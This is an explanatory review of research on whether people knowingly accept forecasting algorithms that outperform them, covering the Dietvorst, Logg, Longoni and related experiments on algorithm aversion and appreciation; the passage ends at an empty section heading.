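# Whether people knowingly accept algorithms that outperform them, and what they trade away

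## What does it mean to accept a better algorithm knowingly?

A driver can choose her route to work from what she knows of the roads, or take the one a navigation app computes from maps and traffic reports. If the app's routes are faster on average, taking them serves her goal of arriving sooner. People now face the same choice in many other tasks, where an algorithm can forecast, invest or negotiate better than they can. Researchers have compared human with mechanical judgement since the 1920s. The question of whether people will use an algorithm they know is better is newer, and experiments on it have given conflicting answers.

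An algorithm here means any mechanical procedure that produces a judgement or decision, from a formula with two variables to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, use the word nearly as broadly, for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule. Ordinary people seem to mean something similar. When Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 226 people for a definition, 42% of the answers described mathematics or an equation and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure.

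Algorithm aversion means choosing a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Algorithm appreciation means giving a judgement more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when the same judgement comes from a human. A single person can show both, because giving weight to an algorithm's judgement is different from choosing the algorithm over a human.

### What the person has to know

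The driver accepts the app knowingly if she knows that an algorithm is choosing the route, how its routes compare with her own, and what she gives up by following them.

People know that an algorithm is at work less often than one might expect. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It*, Maese's report for the polling company Gallup, found that nearly all Americans use products with AI features and that 64% do not realise it. Brookings, in *How are Americans using AI*, dates the survey to late 2024 and counts navigation apps among the products. The 64% figure probably overstates how many people are unaware of the algorithm, since a driver may never think of her app as AI but still know that a computer works out the route. It is less clear what customers of the clothing service Stitch Fix know. The service combines algorithmic and human selection, but every box contains a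 personal note from a stylist, which, as Logg and colleagues remark, directs the customer's attention to the human part.

A comparison of performance is harder to get. The driver cannot take both routes on the same morning, so she rarely learns whether her own would have been faster. Knowing that the app is good in general does not help her much. She needs to know how its routes compare with hers on similar trips, and she may know a shortcut that no map shows. A better algorithm can also still make mistakes. One that is right in 60% of cases outperforms a person who is right in 50%, but it is still wrong in 40%. Someone who accepts it believing that it never fails has misunderstood what they are accepting.

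Experimenters can supply the comparison that the driver lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues had some participants make 15 forecasts and, after each one, showed them their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true result. In the advice experiments of Logg and colleagues, participants learned only whether a number came from an algorithm or from other people, not how accurate either had been. They could follow the algorithm on a general hunch about algorithms, so they were hardly accepting a better algorithm knowingly.

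What the driver gives up depends on how much she hands over. If the app proposes a route and she decides whether to take it, the app gives advice. If she takes a driverless taxi that picks every turn, she delegates, meaning that the algorithm decides or acts without her approving each step. People also delegate to AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for them, such as finding and booking a whole trip. Advice leaves the driver the final say, the power to approve, change or refuse the algorithm's decision, while delegation takes away some or all of it. A person's control premium is the expected gain she forgoes to keep the final say. If a driver insists on her own routes, knowing that they take five minutes longer on average, her control premium is five minutes a trip.

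People's reasons for refusing a better algorithm affect whether evidence can persuade them. A driver who doubts the app may change her mind when she sees its record, but the record gives her no reason to if she simply wants to decide for herself. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran two laboratory experiments with money at stake, one on hiring and one on forecasting, to find out how much of the distrust of algorithms comes from discomfort with giving up authority.

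A person relies on an algorithm when she acts on its output. Even if she knowingly accepts a better algorithm, she may rely on it too much or too little. She overrelies when she acts on output that she could have known was wrong, such as a navigation app's directions towards a bridge after she has passed a closure sign. She underrelies when she rejects correct output, such as a detour around a real traffic jam.

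All this assumes that the goal is hers. A courier may follow the same app because her employer wants more deliveries per shift and requires her to use it. The app is then an imposed algorithm, one that somebody else chose and that she cannot easily refuse, so her compliance is poor evidence that she accepts it. What counts as "better" also depends on the goal. An app that excels at finding fast routes may do badly for a driver who wants a quiet road along the river, and she makes no mistake by ignoring it.

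### Why the question arose

The question matters because algorithms are often better than people. The evidence for this began with a study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois, published by the sociologist Burgess in 1928. For each offender, he tallied 21 factors that experts thought favourable or unfavourable, such as age and previous offences, and gave every factor the same weight. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists did slightly better than the tally at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the tally gave a prediction for every one.

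Psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, reviewed the roughly 20 such comparisons that existed by then. In clinical prediction an expert judges the case mentally, while in statistical or mechanical prediction a formula combines the data. Meehl scored one study in the experts' favour, but its statistics were inflated and it should have been scored as a tie. With that correction, the formula equalled or beat the experts in every study. The experts always had the data used in the formula, and in several studies they had more.

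Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgement. Grove and Meehl, describing the same studies, counted a clear win only where the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By this rule the formulas won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and the other 64 were about even. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues put the formulas' clear wins at 33% to 47% of studies and the experts' at 6% to 16%. Experience made little or no difference to how well the experts did. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less, so the comparison, if anything, favoured them.

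None of this establishes that an algorithm is better at any given task. The studies cover predictions about such things as diagnosis, parole and job success, and in nearly half of them, relying on the expert instead of the algorithm sacrificed little or no accuracy. The response to these findings was puzzling. Grove and Meehl wrote that after more than six decades of them, most professionals still used their own judgement to make predictions. For a long time, the evidence that people distrust algorithms came largely from reports like this one. Logg and colleagues note that decades passed before anyone tested that distrust by experiment.

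### How researchers measure acceptance

The most demanding test is a binding choice with money at stake. In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants played a business school admissions officer and made 10 forecasts of how well real students had done. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of a student's true standing earned a dollar. Before starting, participants chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus "for all 10 rounds", so they could not follow the model for some students and overrule it for others. This comes close to delegation, and Dietvorst and colleagues used it to find out whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err.

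Researchers attach money to the choice because participants lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question carelessly. Many experiments on AI-assisted decisions have no such stake, so participants earn the same whether they follow the algorithm or ignore it. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments in this field, all with online crowd workers. Of the 88 that described the components of pay, only 47 reported a bonus on top of the base payment.

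For advice, researchers more often use the weight of advice. The participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and makes a final estimate. Then:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues asked people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds. (He weighed 164.) The weight of advice measures how far a participant moves from her first guess towards the advice, from 0% if she ignores it to 100% if she adopts it. If she first guesses 143 pounds, 20 below the advice, moving to 149 gives a weight of advice of 30%, and moving to 152 gives 45%. Participants averaged 30% when they believed that the advice came from other people and 45% when they believed that it came from an algorithm. The advice was the mean of 415 people's guesses in both cases, so the description of its source alone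 accounts for the gap. Both groups moved too little. People should generally move half-way towards the opinion of one randomly selected person, and further towards the average of hundreds of guesses.

Weight of advice is an incomplete measure. It is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. It also ignores confidence. According to *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (2015), people often keep their first estimate when the advice is close to it but feel surer of it afterwards, so they have used the advice even though its measured weight is zero. Averages can mislead as well. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed the data of Logg and colleagues along with two other sets, and in each the individual scores fell into three groups, so an average weight of 45% may describe hardly anyone. The preference for algorithms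 came from people's initial decision whether to adopt the advice, not from how far they blended it with their own guess.

Economists prefer to measure people's preference for control as a price. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf proposed a menu that varies the payment for ceding control to an algorithm. Suppose the algorithm earns a participant €10 on average and her own decisions earn her €8. The first line of the menu offers her the algorithm with nothing extra, the next adds €1, and so on. If she refuses the first offer and accepts the second, she has turned down an expected gain of €2 but accepted one of €3, so her control premium, the amount she would give up to keep control, is between €2 and €3. This holds only if she believes the figures. If she privately expects to earn €10.50 by herself, she would give the same two answers even if she placed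 no value on control. That is a good reason to run the menu both with and without information about the algorithm's performance, as Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf did.

The simplest method is to ask people about their attitudes. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) presented ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks, to representative samples in six countries. A strong majority in every country preferred a human decision-maker, but respondents gave up nothing by saying so.

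### Why the measures can disagree about the same person

A participant who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's number, but would have moved only 30% towards the same number from other people, shows algorithm appreciation. She has still left 55% of the weight on her own first guess. If she has to choose outright between herself and the algorithm, she may well choose herself, which counts as algorithm aversion if the algorithm is at least as good. She can show both appreciation and aversion without changing her mind about anything. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate rather than a stranger's.

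People's choices also don't always match what they say they believe about algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that psychologists have found people sticking to an intuitive judgement even while they grant that another judgement is more likely to be right. Such a person would rate the algorithm highly on a confidence scale and still bet on her own judgement. Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them* describes the opposite mismatch, in which people say that algorithms are best avoided but choose differently in concrete situations.

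The clearest evidence that people's stated attitudes don't match their use of advice comes from *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023). Participants forecasting geopolitical events said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences had no effect on how much either kind of advice changed their forecasts. The change depended on how far the advice was from their initial forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them.

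Results can appear to differ between tasks when the difference is in how acceptance was measured. Earlier studies had found that people who saw how forecasts turned out moved away from algorithms when they forecast from cues, such as a student's grades, and towards algorithms when they continued a time series, such as monthly sales. But the studies with cues had asked people to choose a forecast, while those with time series had measured how far people took advice, known as weight of advice. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, had people choose in the time series task as well, and the contradiction disappeared. A binding choice by participants who have seen both track records is better evidence of whether people will knowingly hand a task over. When weight of advice is measured, participants keep the final say throughout,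 so even a weight of 100% cannot show that they would give it up.

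## Do people choose an algorithm after watching it beat them?

Most people do not choose the better algorithm if they have just watched it make mistakes and can choose only once. The best-known evidence is five experiments published by Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015, in which 2,367 people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. The model was the better bet in every experiment. Most later experiments also found that people are less willing to use an algorithm after seeing its mistakes, but some people start choosing a better algorithm when they can try it repeatedly.

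### The contest

Dietvorst and colleagues used two forecasting tasks. In the admissions task, participants forecast a business school student's percentile among classmates from details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience. In the airline task, they forecast a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers in 2011. They had five facts about each state, including its population rank and its number of major airports. In both tasks, the models used the same facts as the participants.

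Four of the experiments randomly varied what participants saw before they placed their bets. One group made practice forecasts and learned how each had turned out, while another saw the model's forecasts beside the true results. A third group did both and could compare the model's errors with the human's. A control group did neither. The practice covered 15 students or 10 states and was unpaid. In the remaining experiment, all 206 participants saw how both the model and the human had performed.

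The binding bet covered 10 forecasts in the admissions task but one in the airline task, where a forecast paid $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Most participants chose between the algorithm's forecasts and their own, but in one admissions experiment the human forecasts came from a participant in an earlier session.

The models' forecasts were clearly more accurate than the humans'. A correlation of 0 means forecasts and results are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. In the admissions task, the model's forecasts correlated with the results at .53 and the humans' at .16. In the airline task, the correlations were .92 and .69. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task.

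In the first admissions experiment, participants could earn up to $10, with $1 for each of ten forecasts that landed within 5 percentiles of the truth. On average, they would have earned $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own. The model was the better forecaster, but participants who watched it still saw it miss the target about four times in five.

### The bets

*Reproducing the original findings*, a guide to re-running the analysis from the original data, gives the exact counts for the larger of the two airline experiments:

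| What participants saw before betting | Participants | Bet on the model |
|---|---|---|
| No forecasts | 267 | 145 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 157 (60%) |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 111 (44%) |
| Both | 255 | 106 (42%) |

Of the people who had not seen the model at work, 57% bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. The 57% fits the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found in people who knew nothing of an algorithm's record. Participants' own errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but seeing those errors made no reliable difference to their choice.

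Good luck in practice, which might have convinced some people that they were the better forecasters, explains little of the reluctance to choose the model. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 participants who saw both records had seen the model do better than they did. Of the 255 people in the last row, 230 had watched the model make smaller errors on average than they did. Even if all 106 who bet on the model were among those 230, fewer than half of the people who had watched it beat them chose it. In three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, people who had seen the model beat them were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it forecast. In the smaller airline experiment, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

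The fall was larger in the first admissions experiment, where the model's advantage was smaller. Daniel Kluver, reviewing the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues on his website, estimated that across all the experiments, roughly 60–70% of participants who had not seen the model forecast chose it, compared with 20–40% of those who had. Some of the airline counts in the table are outside these ranges.

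Participants were less willing to bet on the model after seeing it err even when the human forecaster was a stranger, so wounded pride cannot fully explain the result. They still bet on it more often than participants in the matching experiment, who chose between the model and themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger when the algorithm would replace people's own forecasts, but they warn against reading too much into a comparison between experiments.

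### Why the model's mistakes counted for more

Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably go on trusting her judgement, but if her GPS had sent her that way, she might be reluctant to use it again.

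The confidence ratings fit this. In the first admissions experiment, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts rated their confidence in it at 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7 whatever they had seen. In all four experiments, a statistical analysis linked the turn away from the model to the loss of confidence in it, but not to confidence in the human.

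Some of that lost confidence was deserved. Control participants in the first admissions experiment guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but its real rate was about 18%. People who had watched it guessed 28% or 37%, depending on whether they had also made forecasts themselves, so watching made their guesses more accurate. Practice also made people more realistic about themselves. Those who had seen only their own results guessed 27% for their own forecasts, compared with 37% in the control group. But it was a mistake to bet on a worse forecaster after losing confidence in the model. Participants who had seen both records still guessed, on average, that the model would come within 5 percentiles more often than they would, by 37% to 32%.

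Dietvorst and colleagues found something similar when they compared each participant's confidence in the model with their confidence in the human. Participants usually bet on whichever they had more confidence in. Most of those who rated the two equally bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model's forecasts.

One explanation is that people treat human judgement as the default, so a tie gives them no reason to switch. Chicago Booth, where Dietvorst works, describes a study in which participants kept to human forecasting when they learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal, even though they believed it would outperform them. Dietvorst's reading is that people ask whether the algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better than the alternative. Someone who wants forecasts within 5 percentiles will reject a model she sees miss four times in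 five, without applying the same test to her own forecasts, which miss more often.

The ratings could also be flawed. Two people who both answer 3 on a five-point scale may still differ in which forecaster they trust slightly more. Participants also gave their ratings after placing their bets, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match. And people may want to make the decision themselves, a possibility that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf tested directly. That wish cannot explain participants' choice of a stranger's forecasts over the model's, because they gave up the decision either way.

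Participants were also less likely to choose the model when the target was easier to hit. In the experiment where everyone saw both records, some participants earned their dollar for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of 5. They were no less confident in the model than other participants, but they were more confident in themselves, with an average rating of 3.2 against 2.7. An easier target helps both the model and the human, but these participants seem to have considered the benefit only when judging their own chances.

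### The appeal of a near-perfect forecast

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti later offered a different account in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They argue that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and being off by 12. A person who feels errors this way will like a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right, even if some of the forecaster's other predictions are very wrong.

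An invented example shows how this can favour the worse forecaster. A bakery wants to know how many cakes it will sell each day. A formula is off by 4 cakes every day. The baker is exactly right on four days out of ten and off by 10 cakes on the other six, so her average error is 6. Suppose that the owner's annoyance grows with the square root of the error, which is one simple way to represent diminishing sensitivity. Her average annoyance per day is then:

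formula: √4 = 2.00

baker: (4 × √0 + 6 × √10) ÷ 10 ≈ 1.90

The owner prefers the baker, although the baker's average error is half as large again as the formula's.

Whether her preference is reasonable depends on the consequences of errors. If each cake too many or too few costs $5, the formula's errors cost $20 a day and the baker's $30, so her preference loses her $10 a day. But in a contest that paid only for exact forecasts, the baker would win on four days out of ten and the formula would never win. Some real problems are like the contest, such as a salvage crew's search when it can cover only one small patch of seabed. The crew gains nothing from an estimate that is 4 miles off instead of 10, so it should prefer the method that is almost exactly right more often. When large errors are ruinous, as with the dose of a dangerous drug, a patient might sensibly choose the steadier method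 even if its average error were slightly larger.

Several of Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments isolate the preference for a chance at a perfect forecast. According to Chicago Booth, participants paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a better chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. When two models performed equally well on average, people preferred the one with more perfect or near-perfect forecasts, even though it also made worse mistakes. A dislike of algorithms cannot explain these choices, because both options were models.

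In another set of studies, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The researchers varied how unpredictable the outcome was. Greater unpredictability made the algorithm less likely to produce a perfect forecast, as it would any forecaster, yet participants chose their own forecasts more often. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they cared more about the chance of a perfect forecast, which they believed was higher with their own.

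This account does not explain everything in the 2015 experiments. The admissions bet paid only for exact hits and near misses, which can justify backing an erratic forecaster, but the model had more of those than the humans did. Participants generally did not believe otherwise. In the larger airline experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked how many of the 50 states each forecaster would rank exactly right. People who had seen both records answered about 16 for the model and 9 for themselves, while the true figures were 6 and 2. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be perfect, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it at work and 55% if they had. The belief clearly helps, since 55% is well above the 43% among everyone who had seen the model, but the model's mistakes still put off some people who held it.

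The two accounts can both be right. Diminishing sensitivity explains why people turn down good algorithms when outcomes are hard to predict. The 2015 experiments show that seeing an algorithm make errors makes people less willing to use it, even when the task stays the same.

### Replications and contrary results

The original result has held up in the checks made on it. *Reproducing the original findings* recovered the published figures for the larger airline experiment from the raw data, and an automated check of the statistics in the whole original paper found no inconsistencies. Its companion chapter, *Replication report resources*, identifies only one published replication, also of the airline task, with an effect similar in size to the original difference of about 14 percentage points. That is little replication for a paper that so much later research builds on, and it did not test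 the larger effect in the admissions task.

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, studied advice instead of a binding bet. After bad advice, people's use of automated advice fell significantly more than their use of human advice, but the researchers did not find that people generally used human advice more. These results contradict the idea that people dislike algorithms from the start and support the idea that they punish algorithms more harshly for mistakes. Participants also said they had much more in common with the human advisers, although they had no relationship with them.

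Whether such a result counts against algorithm aversion depends partly on the definition. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some researchers use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others include any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be better. Prahl and Van Swol's finding counts against aversion in the broader sense, but it doesn't show what people do when they know the algorithm is better.

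In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed people through successive forecasts after an otherwise good adviser had given them bad advice. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion. But the study divided 87 participants between its experimental groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants were also, again, taking advice, which they could use in part.

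*Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021) poses the more serious challenge. In its experiment, 143 students forecast over 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. In each round, they could make their own forecast or leave it to an algorithm, and a correct forecast earned 50 cents either way. The students knew how the price was determined, including the odds of the random shocks that moved it. They also knew that the algorithm was right 70% of the time, and test questions checked that they had understood this. Guessing would be right about half the time, so over the 40 rounds a student could expect to earn €14 by always delegating and €10 by following intuition.

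The students used the algorithm in 25% of decisions in the first five rounds, 42% in rounds 6 to 10, and 51% in the last five. Nearly all of the rise came in the first half of the experiment. After each round the students saw how much they had earned and how much they would have earned by always delegating. Filiz and colleagues think this feedback corrected the students' inflated view of their own ability. Every student received it, so the experiment cannot rule out that some of them grew tired of making forecasts. Students could also match the algorithm by working through the price formula with a calculator, but only five did.

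Experience made people less willing to use the model in 2015 but more willing to use the algorithm here. One likely reason is that the students could change their minds every round. They risked 50 cents by trying the algorithm once, and could go back to their own forecasts straight afterwards. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to commit to a choice after unpaid practice, so they could not learn from the results of the bet itself. They also could not adjust the model's forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were more willing to choose an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

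The feedback also differed. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the size of each error but left them to work out who was ahead, while the students in Wolfsburg saw a running total of what they lost by relying on their own forecasts. The students' forecasts of whether the price would rise were also either right or wrong, with no degrees of error. They could not accept larger misses in exchange for a better chance of a near-perfect forecast, so the preference that Dietvorst and Bharti describe favours the algorithm in this task.

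Even after 35 rounds in which the screen showed what they lost by refusing the algorithm, the students still made about half of their forecasts themselves. That is close to the 42% who bet on the model in the airline experiment after seeing both records. The match may be a coincidence, since the tasks and choices differed so much, but in neither case did a majority act on what the record showed.

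*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar rate of refusal in a different setting. It compared how people at the United States Military Academy at West Point and the general public responded to advice from a decision support system. The general public failed to follow correct advice in 45.1% of cases and the West Point group in 44.4%. These figures measure underreliance on advice, and the study does not replicate the 2015 experiments. In the harder rounds, participants could not check whether the advice was right, so some who rejected it may have had sensible doubts. The paper also describes its measure of aversion as narrow.

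### When the algorithm is a modern AI system

The models in the 2015 experiments were fixed formulas that always gave the same forecast for the same facts about a student and did not improve with practice. Participants judged the model better than themselves at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes. They judged themselves better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and they were right about learning, because a fixed formula doesn't change unless someone updates it.

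People seem to hold this belief even about algorithms that do learn. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn is therefore one way to reduce the aversion. Dietvorst similarly suggested to Chicago Booth that people may think a machine-learning algorithm is more likely to be near-perfect than a fixed one with the same record, but he had not tested this.

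If he is right, people will accept modern AI systems more readily than they accepted the 2015 models, but sometimes for a bad reason. A user may forgive a mistake because "it learns" and then see the same mistake again, since a developer can improve a system without correcting that particular error. Updates also make a system's record less useful for predicting its performance. Fifteen forecasts by a formula are fair evidence about its sixteenth, but last year's results from a chatbot may come from a model that its developer has since replaced. And because the same chatbot writes letters, plans trips and gives investment advice, users may judge it on one task by its success at another, when they need to compare it with their own performance on the task at hand.

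High expectations could make the fall in confidence steeper. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, a paper on financial advice from AI, traces algorithm aversion partly to a "perfect automation schema", the expectation that an automated system will never err. This expectation leads people to read a single error as proof that the system is fundamentally flawed. In 2015, control participants in the larger airline experiment showed something similar when they expected a simple statistical model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who expect even more from an AI system would be more disappointed by its errors.

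People may keep using an AI system that rarely fails at a task, because they see few errors. Dietvorst and colleagues assumed that people would stay with an algorithm if it outperformed humans by a large enough margin, although halving the error was not enough. They pointed to the 2012 US presidential election, when the statistician Nate Silver's model called all 50 states correctly and many journalists and bloggers welcomed its success as a boost for statistical prediction. They doubted that this enthusiasm would extend to algorithms that people had seen make mistakes.

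Better technology can achieve that kind of record only where outcomes are predictable. A shop's sales next quarter, share prices and the course of many illnesses all depend partly on events that have not happened yet, so even the best possible AI system will make visible errors in predicting them. If Dietvorst and Bharti are right, people will keep preferring their own judgement in these fields, even when they know that the system does better on average.

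## For which tasks do people prefer the algorithm?

People prefer an algorithm mainly for tasks that they think it does better than humans and that do not seem to call for personal treatment. For example, they tend to favour its forecast of a product's sales but hesitate to let it diagnose them. Researchers have also tried to explain these preferences by whether the task is objective or subjective, and by whether it involves a moral decision. In most of these experiments, participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so their preferences reflect what they expected of it.

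### Advice on songs, dates and world events

Logg and colleagues found that people guessing a man's weight from a photograph relied more on the same advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. People also preferred the algorithm's advice in matters of taste or feeling. When 215 people predicted the coming week's chart positions of ten songs, they moved 37% of the way towards advice from an algorithm and 21% of the way towards the same advice from other people. Another 286 people read about a man or a woman, saw a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny the first person would find the second. They moved 38% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 26% towards other people's.

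In the matchmaking experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice about 11 percentage points more weight than human advice, but researchers in the field expected the opposite. Logg and colleagues showed the materials to 119 academics, recruited through personal requests and the mailing list of a society for research on judgement, and asked them to predict the result. Those with more accurate predictions had a better chance of winning a $100 bonus. On average, the academics predicted that participants would give human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's.

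Participants also favoured the algorithm when they had to choose. Of 52 people who could pick their adviser for the photograph task, 39 picked the algorithm over another participant. In Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task, before seeing any forecasts, 88% of participants bet on the statistical model when the alternative was another participant, and 66% did when the alternative was their own forecast.

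However, the two descriptions of the advice gave participants different information. In the song experiment, one group read that the forecast combined 275 people's predictions, while the other read only that an algorithm had estimated it. Someone in the algorithm group could reasonably imagine a model built on years of chart data, which would deserve more weight than 275 guesses.

Logg and colleagues removed most of this ambiguity in a further experiment with 671 people. Some participants received advice from one person, chosen at random from 314, and others from an algorithm that used the estimates of all 314. Participants moved their own estimates 24% of the way towards the single person's and 34% of the way towards the algorithm's. To be as accurate as possible, they should have moved halfway towards the person's estimate and all the way to the algorithm's, because one more guess adds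 almost nothing to 314. So although they preferred the algorithm, they made worse use of its advice, falling 66 percentage points short of the ideal compared with 26 for the person's.

Experienced professionals did not share the preference. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people who worked in US national security, most of them government employees or contractors, and compared them with 301 members of the public. Both groups repeated the photograph task and made three forecasts, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The advice on these forecasts was the average prediction from a public forecasting tournament, labeled as coming from either forecasters or an algorithm. The public again gave the algorithm more weight, but the professionals gave little weight to either source. The professionals' forecasts were less accurate than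 the public's when the advice was attributed to an algorithm, and about as accurate when it was attributed to forecasters.

This looks more like overconfidence than algorithm aversion, since the professionals ignored human advice too. Three forecasts are also too few to judge anyone's accuracy well. In one of them, the advice gave a 12% chance to an event that did happen, so a participant who ignored it may have done better. Still, the finding casts some doubt on the idea that expertise teaches people when to use an algorithm, because these professionals made forecasts at work more often than the public did.

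### Matters of taste

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) proposed in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trust and use algorithms less when a task seems subjective. Their explanation, in *Let the Machine Decide*, is that people believe machines share human logic but not human emotion. People therefore expect an algorithm to do badly at tasks that humans approach with feeling or intuition, even where it does well.

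Whether a task seems subjective depends partly on how people describe it. Boston University's summary of *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* reports a field experiment in which people saw online advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. More of them clicked when the advertisement presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date. The two field studies by Castelo and colleagues had over 56,000 participants, but clicking takes little effort, and someone who clicks out of curiosity may never follow the advice.

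Matchmaking is a subjective task, yet people gave more weight to the algorithm. Castelo and colleagues suggest this is because the participants of Logg and colleagues were deciding for other people, while most research on algorithm aversion asked people to decide for themselves. Participants who misjudged a match would not bear the consequences. This explanation is plausible, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison to confirm it.

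A preference for human advice in matters of taste is also hard to call a mistake. When a person chooses a film for herself, the only standard is whether she enjoys it, and a friend who knows her may be a better guide than an algorithm. Researchers can rarely show that the algorithm is at least as good by that standard.

### Patients who feel unique

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. They attribute this to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that an algorithm will overlook what is particular about the patient. Neither distance nor taste explains the reluctance, because the result matters to the patient and a diagnosis can be right or wrong.

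Several of Longoni and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. People who considered themselves more unique showed stronger resistance. The resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI supported a doctor's decision instead of replacing it. The finding about care for somebody else also fits Castelo's explanation of the matchmaking result.

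What people do when they know that the AI is better is a separate matter, and three of the experiments address it. Participants rated their preference between two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference. The first provider was always human. The second was human for some participants and an AI for others, and its record was equal to the first provider's, slightly better or much better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, drew attention to the average ratings when the second provider was an AI with the better record:

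| Medical service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Judging a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Implanting a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Every average is on the AI's side of 4. With equal records, participants were indifferent or preferred the human.

Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted medical AI even when they knew it performed better. Their evidence was that participants offered a superior AI were less enthusiastic about it than a separate group was about a superior human doctor. Pezzo and Beckstead point out that this difference could reflect an extra liking for human doctors rather than a rejection of AI. Participants choosing between a superior AI and an inferior doctor leaned towards the AI.

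Both sides ended up close to agreement. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni and colleagues described resistance to AI as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as performance. Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed this but warned that other researchers cite such work as if no advantage in accuracy could outweigh the resistance. Pezzo and Beckstead's own reading also has limits. When the AI was only slightly better at screening for skin cancer, the average rating was barely distinguishable from indifference, and an average of 4.64 is consistent with many people preferring the doctor.

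People may prefer doctors to algorithms partly because they overestimate how well they understand doctors' decisions. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge ran five experiments with 2,699 people and traced resistance to medical algorithms to this overestimate and to the difficulty people have understanding algorithms. A patient who rejects an algorithm as a "black box" may therefore understand her doctor's reasoning only slightly better.

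### Decisions about life and death

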